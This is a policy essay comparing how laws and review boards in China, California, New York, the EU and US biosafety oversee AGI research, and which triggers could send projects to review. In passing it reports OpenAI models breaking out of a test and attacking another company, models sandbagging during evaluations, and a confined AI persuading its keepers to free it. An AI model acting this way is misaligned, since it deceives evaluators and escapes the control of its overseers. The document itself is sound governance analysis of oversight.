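Reviewers must consider fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and the balance of benefit and risk. Controllability is the most important criterion for AGI. A committee must check whether users can intervene in the system's basic operation, whether the model can handle extreme situations, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

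It is unclear how much AGI research this covers. The list of AI projects that need a second review is essentially the same as the 2023 list, and no item on it refers to training compute, general capability or self-improvement. A general chatbot probably falls under the list's category of software that can influence public opinion, but it may not need the second review if another approval or registration scheme already covers it and makes ethical compliance a condition.

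The Chinese government seems to have had other dangers in mind. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. CSET's translation of an earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, summarises the purpose of review as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party.

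A company's committee also depends on the company for its staff and money, though the company must let it work independently. The measures themselves set no fines for starting a project without approval, and the penalties come from other laws. The organisation where the breach occurred has the main responsibility for investigating it, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation itself or its leaders are suspected.

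The system is still being built. A pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in one or two cities in each participating province. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) reports that provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews of high-risk work in that time, a small number for the world's second-largest producer of notable models. The cities were to report their results afterwards. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that a research institute under the industry ministry is preparing its own service centre. Nobody can yet say how often Chinese committees reject AI projects, or whether one has ever refused a frontier model.

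### California's SB 53

California's law, which came into force in January 2026, is much narrower than the Chinese measures and defines catastrophe much more clearly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

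The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Sotala and Yampolskiy were worried about the last of these. The Horizon Europe question and the Chinese list don't mention it, although both belong to systems in which somebody can refuse a project.

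A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the company's internal use of its models. By the day it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

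No official has to approve any of this. A company could publish an assessment describing a serious risk and release the model the same day. California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis of a draft of the bill, describes annual third-party compliance audits that would have started in 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

SB 53 can still make a review compulsory indirectly, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. A company whose framework requires a safety committee to approve every release can't legally skip the committee. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies also have a reason to write vague frameworks, because more demanding ones expose them to more legal risk.

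Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At the rate of spending Brockman described, that would pay for about ten minutes of OpenAI's computing. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the compute threshold would have to publish some basic information and report incidents, but isn't covered by the penalty clause. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. These employees may be more useful than the fines to a board or regulator that can't see inside a company.

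The main official accounts of how the law is working are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents. By the same date, another state department must recommend whether to change the definitions. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists important questions that California still has to settle, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government verifies the results. The law clearly lets companies design their precautions, but for verification it gives the state reports and no power of its own to enter a company and test a model.

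### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act copies much of the Californian law, including both thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the differences make it stricter. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

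In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley treats the two states' rules on internal use as equivalent and says New York's quarterly summaries match California's. One small difference is that a developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and tell the state, while a developer in New York needs the regulator to agree.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and need not address whether the model is safe. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

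New York is only now assembling the staff to run this. A new office in the Department of Financial Services made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The governor said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office can make rules, but the Act specifically mentions rules on further reporting and publication, so requiring a kill switch might need new legislation. Registration opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

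The Act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's researchers computing power. SB 53 has no such exemption. A rich university would easily exceed its revenue threshold, and only the compute threshold keeps academic projects outside the law.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits are not due to begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they come after the fact, and a project could comply fully with the law and still be a bad idea.

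All these state laws are vulnerable to a change in federal policy. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates products, so it exempts most research. One exemption covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development of any AI before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university could run an AGI project for years under the first exemption. A company can't usually claim that science is its only purpose, but it can rely on the second while it builds the product.

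The second exemption gives frontier companies only limited relief, because anyone who plans to sell a very capable model in Europe has to prepare before the sale. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

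A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise to:

- write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office;
- assess at least four risks, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control;
- bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions;
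- send the AI Office a report on each model by about the time they release it.

The companies also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. That amounts to a compulsory review that can end in a refusal, but each company does the review itself.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue the limit would be $900 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU has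 a form of stop power. That power applies to models that have reached the market, so it may never cover a model that a company builds and keeps entirely to itself.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who must comply | What has to happen first | Who can refuse on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | Applicants for EU grants | Ethics screening before the grant agreement | The Commission, by withholding the money |
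| China's measures of 2023 and 2026 | Universities, institutes and companies whose work may pose ethical risks | Committee approval before the project starts | The organisation's committee or a service centre, and government experts for listed work |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Publication of a framework and, by release, a risk summary | Nobody outside the company |
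| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, except universities doing academic research | As in California, plus registration | Nobody outside the company |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of general-purpose models for the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Risk assessment and, for signatories, a report to the AI Office by about the time of release | The company, and the Commission once the model is on the market |

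### One project and the bodies with a hold on it

Suppose four researchers at a European university want to turn an open-weight model into an agent that rewrites and tests its own training code. They have a Horizon Europe grant, $100,000 in cloud credits from an American company, and a model that Alibaba released under a permissive licence.

The Commission can require a review. The team has to declare that it is developing AI, the ethics experts can demand an independent adviser, and the Commission can refuse to sign. The team's university can also require a review if it has a rule covering this sort of work. If the university's ethics committee considers only research on people, the application may never reach it, because the experiment involves none.

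The cloud company could make a review a condition of the credits. Credit schemes usually ask for a short description of the project, so the company already reads something like a proposal. In practice, its terms of service forbid certain harmful or illegal uses, and it can close an account that breaks them, but this doesn't involve judging whether the research is wise. Alibaba has no practical way to make the team accept a review, because a permissive licence lets anybody modify the model and the company can't recall the copies.

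No AI statute that applies to the team requires a review either. The AI Act's research exemption covers the project, and its computing falls far below the European and Californian thresholds. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip, the credits buy 40,000 hours, or about 1.4 × 10^23 operations even at the chip's full speed. That is roughly a seventieth of the European threshold and a 700th of the Californian one. California's SB 53 is harder to apply if the open-weight model itself took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law counts the original training run together with later modifications, but it doesn't clearly specify whether a team that modifies another developer's model inherits the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which are clearer, a team that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train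 the original.

If the researchers decline the grant, the Commission can no longer require a review, and it loses any checks it had planned for later. The university keeps its authority, though a rule that covered only EU-funded work would no longer apply. The cloud company can require a review only while the team needs its credits, which may not be long. Training Stanford's s1 model took about seven H100-hours, which would cost less than $20 at the same price, so a team working on that scale could pay for its own computing.

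The same four people would face even less review at a university in California or New York. A National Science Foundation grant would not require them to answer questions about their agent's safety, SB 53 would not apply to such a small project, and the RAISE Act would explicitly exempt them. At a Chinese university, they would need a committee's approval with or without a grant, and if they resigned and continued the project at home, they would have to take it to a service centre. But they would have to apply only if the project might pose an ethical risk, and the project's own leader would be the first to judge whether it might.

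## Existing boards that review hazardous research

American research institutions already have three kinds of review board: IRBs; animal care and use committees, which protect laboratory animals; and institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which review work with recombinant DNA and other biological hazards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, calls them "three foundational pillars" of oversight in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

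In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, compared institutional review boards (IRBs), animal research committees and institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) to work out what an AI board should copy. In September 2019, US government registers listed 11,913 IRBs, 1,152 American animal committees and 1,362 IBCs.

### How the three boards began and how they work

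IRBs grew out of abuses in medical research. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg Code responded to the experiments of Nazi doctors by making a subject's consent essential. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described many medical experiments that had exposed patients to undue risk, usually without telling them. The public later learned of the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers had followed black men with syphilis for 40 years with no safeguards and no outside evaluation. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Common Rule of 1991 turned these principles into procedures for human research sponsored by 18 federal agencies and departments.

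Jordan traces the animal committees to veterinarians in Chicago, who set up review boards and wrote a guide to laboratory animal care between 1960 and 1963. In 1966 *Life* magazine ran an article comparing animal facilities to concentration camps, and Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act the same year. Congress did not require the committees until 1985, when the profession had been running them for more than 20 years.

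IBCs are the exception, because biologists asked for controls on recombinant DNA before it had hurt anybody. They paused some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar the next year, and NIH turned the outcome into guidelines that required local committees. People who want a board for AGI also have no disaster to cite.

The three compare as follows:

| | IRB | Animal committee | IBC |
|---|---|---|---|
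| What researchers submit | A protocol covering the study's purpose, choice of subjects, procedures, consent forms and handling of data | A protocol covering the species and number of animals, why no alternative would do, and how the team will limit pain | A description of the organisms, the genetic changes, the procedures and the planned containment |
| Who sits on it | At least five people of varied backgrounds, one of them from outside | For federally funded work, at least five people, including a veterinarian and an outsider | At least five people with relevant expertise, two of them from outside, and a biosafety officer for high-containment or large-scale work |
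| Levels of review | Exempt, expedited or full board | One designated member, or the full committee if any member asks for it | Six, from exempt to approval by the director of NIH |
| Power to stop work | Can refuse a project, and later suspend or end its approval | Can refuse a project, and later suspend it | Can refuse most projects; NIH can also suspend or end funding |
| Federal supervisor | Office for Human Research Protections | Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare and the Department of Agriculture | NIH's Office of Science Policy |

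An institution's managers can't overrule a refusal by its IRB or animal committee. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that AI ethics reviews lack this power. The reviews produce plenty of documents, they say, but nobody has the authority to refuse a military use, and each organisation involved can blame the others. In their toy model, a chain of six organisations keeps about 13% of its ability to enforce a restriction, and a formal veto raises this to 100%. The 100% is assumed, so the model illustrates the argument but doesn't support it. Their veto would also be narrower than an IRB's, because it would cover the transfer and deployment of research but not the research itself.

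A board's legal basis matters as much as its powers. The Common Rule and the NIH guidelines bind an institution mainly because it takes federal money, although virtually all American academic institutions apply the Common Rule to every project with human participants, whoever funds it, according to *Human participants in AI research* (2023). The Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice bred for research, but it is an ordinary statute, so it can bind even a drug company that has never had a grant. That makes it the better legal model for AI companies. Jordan notes that a researcher who skips IRB review may face a misconduct charge, and that journals may refuse or retract the work. These penalties would hardly matter to an AI company that doesn't publish its results.

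### Why IRBs fit AI safety poorly

An IRB reviews only research that involves human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. A team that trains a model to rewrite its own code has no such subject. *ESR* (2021), which describes a separate review process that Stanford created for AI projects, says IRBs do not cover most AI research.

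The board would review a study in which volunteers talk to a chatbot, but it would mostly consider whether the volunteers were safe. The lightest reviews are for studies that pose "minimal risk", meaning harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. An hour's conversation with a chatbot could easily meet that standard even if the underlying model were very dangerous.

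According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an IRB should also disregard any distant consequences of applying a study's findings. This excludes the kind of harm that worries people about AGI. The regulation's own example is the effect of research on public policy. The exclusion makes sense there, since a board that could refuse a study because its findings might help one side of a political argument would be a censor. But the exclusion also covers findings that might help somebody build an uncontrollable machine.

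*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommends that institutional review boards (IRBs) also try to reduce risks to living people who aren't subjects but whom the research exposes to harm. An IRB that followed this recommendation would consider the risk of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment during a study, because the harm would come from the experiment itself and not from a later use of the findings. But the advice isn't binding, and the IRB would see the study only if it also had human subjects.

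Congress or the agencies could widen the definition of a human subject, but it isn't obvious that AI researchers should want them to. *ESR* describes being outside the IRB system as partly an advantage for Stanford's process, because regulations dictate so much of what an IRB does that its attention to ethics can become superficial.

### Why IBCs fit better

An IBC first considers the hazard, including how virulent an organism is, how it spreads, how long it survives in the environment, how much of it the team will handle and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups on this basis. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, which range from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms where people wear suits with their own air supply. A more dangerous organism normally needs a higher level. The committee can therefore approve a hazardous project on condition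 that the team works in a laboratory with a suitable biosafety level, which is often more useful than simply approving or rejecting the project.

The NIH guidelines also require different levels of review for different experiments. Buying genetically modified mice is usually exempt. A team that creates modified rodents needing only the lowest containment has to notify the committee when it starts. A team needs approval before it tests modified microbes on whole animals at the second containment level or above.

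Experiments in the top tier need permission from NIH as well as the committee's approval. MTSU (2026), a guide for researchers at Middle Tennessee State University, lists two kinds. One is giving a microbe a drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, which needs the NIH director's approval. The other is making DNA that contains the genes for toxins so lethal that 100 billionths of a gram or less per kilogram of body weight is enough to kill half the animals exposed.

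For decades, the national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee sat above the local committees. Its 15 members held public hearings on projects that raised unusual scientific, ethical or community concerns. In 2018 NIH proposed to stop registering gene-therapy protocols and to change the committee's role, because other regulators were collecting the same information. In April 2019 the committee became a forum for discussing new technologies in general, so it had largely stopped reviewing individual projects by the time Jordan's design for an AI equivalent appeared that October. This change is a weaker objection to a national committee for AI, because no other American regulator is doing the work there.

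Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) must publish the minutes of all meetings held since June 2025, with allowable redactions. Institutions must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, or immediately if somebody may have been exposed at biosafety level 3 or 4.

In August 2026 NIH (2026) published a draft policy that would extend the system from recombinant DNA to biohazards generally, including unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions. Institutions now register their committees and update the details every year. Under the draft, they would instead submit a written assurance that they will comply, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. The government learns little from registration beyond the fact that a committee exists, whereas NIH could reject an assurance.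 NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026.

### Dual-use biology after the 2025 order

IBCs ordinarily work to prevent accidents. Dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, is harder to review because even an experiment that goes perfectly can teach somebody to make a weapon. Starting in 2012, US policy required extra review of work on certain dangerous agents if the work might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or defeating a vaccine. The government issued a broader version in 2024.

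A May 2025 executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and called for a new policy. The White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, replacing the 2024 version, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office.

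The United States Government's (2026) policy bans federal funding for research that seeks to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes similar to those of 2012, if this could significantly harm society. Work that might possibly produce one can still get funding, but only after two reviews. The lead researcher must first state in writing whether a project could fall under the policy. If it could, a local committee of at least five life scientists with no stake in the project helps the researcher weigh its risks and benefits, and later write a plan for reducing the risks. A single national body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

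Much of this depends on researchers' honesty about their own work, so the national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. A team whose work turns out to be in the banned class must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

The system is not yet complete. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own instructions, although CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was due in mid-November. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the instructions and the review bodies exist. The policy strongly encourages, but doesn't require, laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures. According to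 the policy, banning all such research would require a new statute.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, writes that the earlier rules were built around a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on the potential consequences of the work. Judging research by its consequences can cover organisms too new to be on a list, but it is slower than checking a list and leads to arguments about what counts. People writing AI rules face the same choice. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects, prevents and treats disease.

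### Jordan's committee for AI

Jordan judged the IBC to be the closest match for AI and added parts of the other two boards to it. Each institution would have its own AI review committee, with about as much power as its existing boards, and the riskiest projects would go on to a federal one. The local committee would need:

- at least seven members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one member of the community from outside the institution;
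- an official who accepts responsibility for it on the institution's behalf;
- professional staff to keep minutes, schedule reviews and track changes to projects;
- registration with a government agency, plus a written assurance of the sort NIH now wants from IBCs.

Researchers would fill in a protocol form describing their team and its expertise, the system they planned to build, the people who would interact with it, and the expected risks and benefits to the team and the wider community. They would also state how long the project would last, where it would happen, whether the system could reach a network, how they would secure it, and what ties they had to industry. They would include a plan for releasing the results and a declaration about dual use or export controls. Jordan meant this list as a minimum, and a board concerned with AGI would want to add training compute and the model the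 team was starting from.

A public registry, like those for clinical trials, would list each project with its location, duration and source of funding. Jordan expects companies to object that this would expose trade secrets, and replies that drug companies have registered trials while protecting theirs.

The federal committee would review projects in Jordan's higher-risk groups and, preferably, those with military uses too. Congress would have to authorise it. Jordan leaves open whether it should belong to an independent commission, the White House science office or the Office of Research Integrity. Nobody would have to submit classroom demonstrations on isolated systems, or the purchase of a commercial AI system to study it. The second exemption is harder to justify now that commercial systems include frontier models.

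Jordan borrows from the animal committees the idea of a "robot veterinarian", an expert in AI systems with real power on the board. One member would also speak for the AI as it became more capable, much as a veterinarian speaks for the animals, and eventually an AI might take on this role. The board would therefore also consider Yampolskiy and Fox's concern about machines that can suffer.

Under Jordan's proposal, the committee would consider the risk of harm from particular projects but not the overall value of AI research. It also would not oversee basic research with only a hypothetical future link to AI, so early theoretical work on AGI might escape review.

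Jordan warns that boards without the power to investigate, or without a proper appeals process, tend to provoke frustration and deliberate evasion. It is also unclear whether the researcher, the responsible official or the board should answer for a learning system that causes harm after approval. Companies are probably the larger difficulty. An assurance works because the institution wants federal money, which frontier developers can do without, so the law that created the federal committee would have to bind them directly.

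### A proposal based on precedent

Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas start from IRBs and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead. They argue that nobody can list the long-term risks of a fast-changing technology in advance, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026). In twentieth-century medicine, which had the same problem, expert boards started with some broad principles and developed precedents.

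The first proposed change is to broaden the idea of a human subject to an "object of research", which would extend protection to an AI system's users, other people it acts on and whole populations affected by its widespread use. This deals with the main fault of the IRB model, because a board could consider harm even in research without volunteers.

The second change is to classification. The risk tiers of the EU's AI Act would stay, but expert boards would assign systems to them case by case, guided by earlier decisions, instead of following categories fixed in the law. Jordan's committee, by contrast, would look a project up in categories written beforehand. That is quicker and lets researchers predict how their project will be classified before they apply, but somebody has to keep the categories up to date. Boards update precedent as they decide new cases, but it helps least with the first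 system of a new kind. And boards can learn from one another only if they publish their decisions, which frontier companies might resist.

Drug approval is a useful example because it binds companies regardless of who funds the research. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. The company then needs separate approval to sell the drug. The AI Act provides less of this early control because it exempts research, so a framework designed to feed into the Act would probably cover systems being prepared for sale but miss the earlier experiments.

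Llopis and colleagues cite CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, as an unforeseen technology that the medical system absorbed. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and Chinese investigators later found that he had used a forged ethics approval.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

An IBC usually has a rough idea of the hazard it is reviewing. If a team wants to work on the anthrax bacterium, reviewers can look up how it infects people and which antibiotics kill it. The team's changes to the organism add uncertainty, but reviewers can start from what is known about its natural form.

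A plan to train a model contains much less of this information. It can specify the data, the size of the model and the training compute. Developers can use these to estimate fairly well how accurately the model will predict text, but not which particular abilities will come with that accuracy. People may discover some abilities only after training, when they think to test for them. The closest equivalent to a parent organism is the previous model in the series, which is least informative when the new model is a large step up. Approval before the work starts is therefore less useful than in biology. The American policy's requirement to stop and report an unexpected result would transfer better, provided that the team tests for such results.

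AI models are also harder to contain than pathogens. An inspector can visit a high-containment laboratory, with its filtered air and locked freezers, whereas a model is a set of files. A thief can copy the files without removing the originals, so the owner may never notice, and deleting the originals doesn't affect the copies. A virus can also multiply outside the laboratory, but it needs hosts, and health officials can isolate and vaccinate people. Unlike a virus, a confined AI might look for arguments to persuade its keepers to let it out, which is close to what Yampolskiy and Fox feared.

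Biology's rules are weaker when the hazard is information. The United States Government policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concerns. The policy applies once somebody plans to create the agent physically. This is a reasonable line for biology, because turning a design into a living organism takes skill, materials and a laboratory. An AI model needs no comparable step, since anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run it.

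## Deciding which projects need review

A biosafety committee can start from a list of organisms. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI projects, so an AI board needs review triggers, which are stated features of a project that oblige its leaders to submit it. Ideally a trigger catches hazardous work before it starts, and somebody other than the applicant can check it. The main candidates all fall short somewhere:

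| Trigger | Who can check it | When a board can know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim of AGI | Anyone who reads the proposal or the team's website | Before the start | Teams that do the same work under another name |
| Risk group | The board, using its own judgement | Before the start, but only as a prediction | Abilities nobody predicted, and harms outside the categories |
| Training compute | The computer supplier, or anyone who sees the plan or the bill | Before the start, roughly | Modified models, and abilities that come from running a model for longer |
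| Measured capability | The developer, and outside testers who have access | After at least some of the training | Abilities nobody tested for, or that a model conceals during tests |
| Type of activity | Supervisors, colleagues and the board | Before the start, unless the plan changes | Ordinary-looking work with a surprising result |

A project's stated aim is the easiest trigger to apply and the easiest to avoid. OpenAI would need review under it, because the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, opens with its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. As with the 2020 survey of AGI projects, a rival could avoid inclusion by describing the same work differently. A team's statement that it is building AGI is still a good reason for the board to ask more questions, but it can't be the only reason.

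### Jordan's four risk groups

Jordan adapted biology's four risk groups for AI. The level of review depends on the group and on what the team plans to do with the system:

| Group | Effect on people or animals | Jordan's example | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to decision-making or welfare | A game that predicts a player's performance and adjusts to it | The team notifies the local committee before starting |
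| 2 | Limited interference, unless somebody takes timely precautions | Autocorrect that makes people worse at writing correctly | The local committee must approve; studies with volunteers also need an IRB and federal advice |
| 3 | Significant interference with decisions, welfare or sense of self | A machine that bonds emotionally with people, as in the film *A.I.* | The local committee and the federal one, which in some cases only advises |
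| 4 | Irreparable interference, with any remedy a distant prospect | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control | The local and federal committees |

Jordan wanted clear categories because vague ones lead committees to set very different requirements for similar research, as has happened with IRBs. The four groups would probably lead to the same inconsistency. One committee might put a companion chatbot in group 2 because most users could easily do without it, while another might choose group 3 because some users fall in love with it.

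The groups also rank projects oddly if the concern is AGI. Autocorrect needs a committee's approval, although Yampolskiy and Fox used spellchecking as an example of work that obviously didn't need it. A program that finds security flaws in other software doesn't interfere with anybody's decision-making or sense of self, so it could plausibly go in group 1. Group 4 is more relevant, but a committee can't tell from a protocol form whether a system will be superintelligent.

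Jordan's examples of what a team might do are more useful than the groups themselves because an applicant can answer questions about specific actions without predicting how humanity will feel. The examples include releasing a self-replicating system onto a network, deploying an AI that has no reliable off switch, and testing a new product on volunteers.

### Criteria a board could measure

Companies' safety frameworks offer firmer criteria. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers twelve developers and lists capability thresholds among the elements their policies share. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its thresholds by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need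 to do so.

A board could rebuild Jordan's top two groups from OpenAI's thresholds, which come in two levels, High and Critical:

| Subject | In place of group 3 (High) | In place of group 4 (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives somebody with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
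| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practical software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new attacks when given only a goal |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer in 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

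Group 2 could use something like the "tracked" levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026. These levels prompt a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a different threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. The company also counts it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

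A board should not copy these thresholds unchanged. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a university would surely want to know about risks of smaller disasters. A university also cannot compare its agent with OpenAI's staff in 2024. The board could instead ask whether any developer has rated the team's starting model, or one with similar public test scores, as High.

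Even the companies' criteria leave room for argument. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, experts disagreed about whether the models had reached the Critical level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports one view that the threshold might require a more severe class of software flaw. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, criticizes the company for never defining a "superhuman" research scientist. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in GPT-5.5's published safety assessment. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests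 will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

A more basic difficulty is that capability measurements come late. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that the model met the threshold. If a review board had waited for this result before asking for an application, the model would already have existed.

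Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, because a model may perform worse when it is being evaluated, a behaviour known as sandbagging. OpenAI responds by finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

Companies can change their thresholds, too. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached the limits in it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version of the policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. A board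 should therefore write dated criteria into its own rules instead of referring to a company's current framework.

### What compute can screen for

Training compute is closer to an objective number, and anyone with the plan can estimate it in advance. The standard rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

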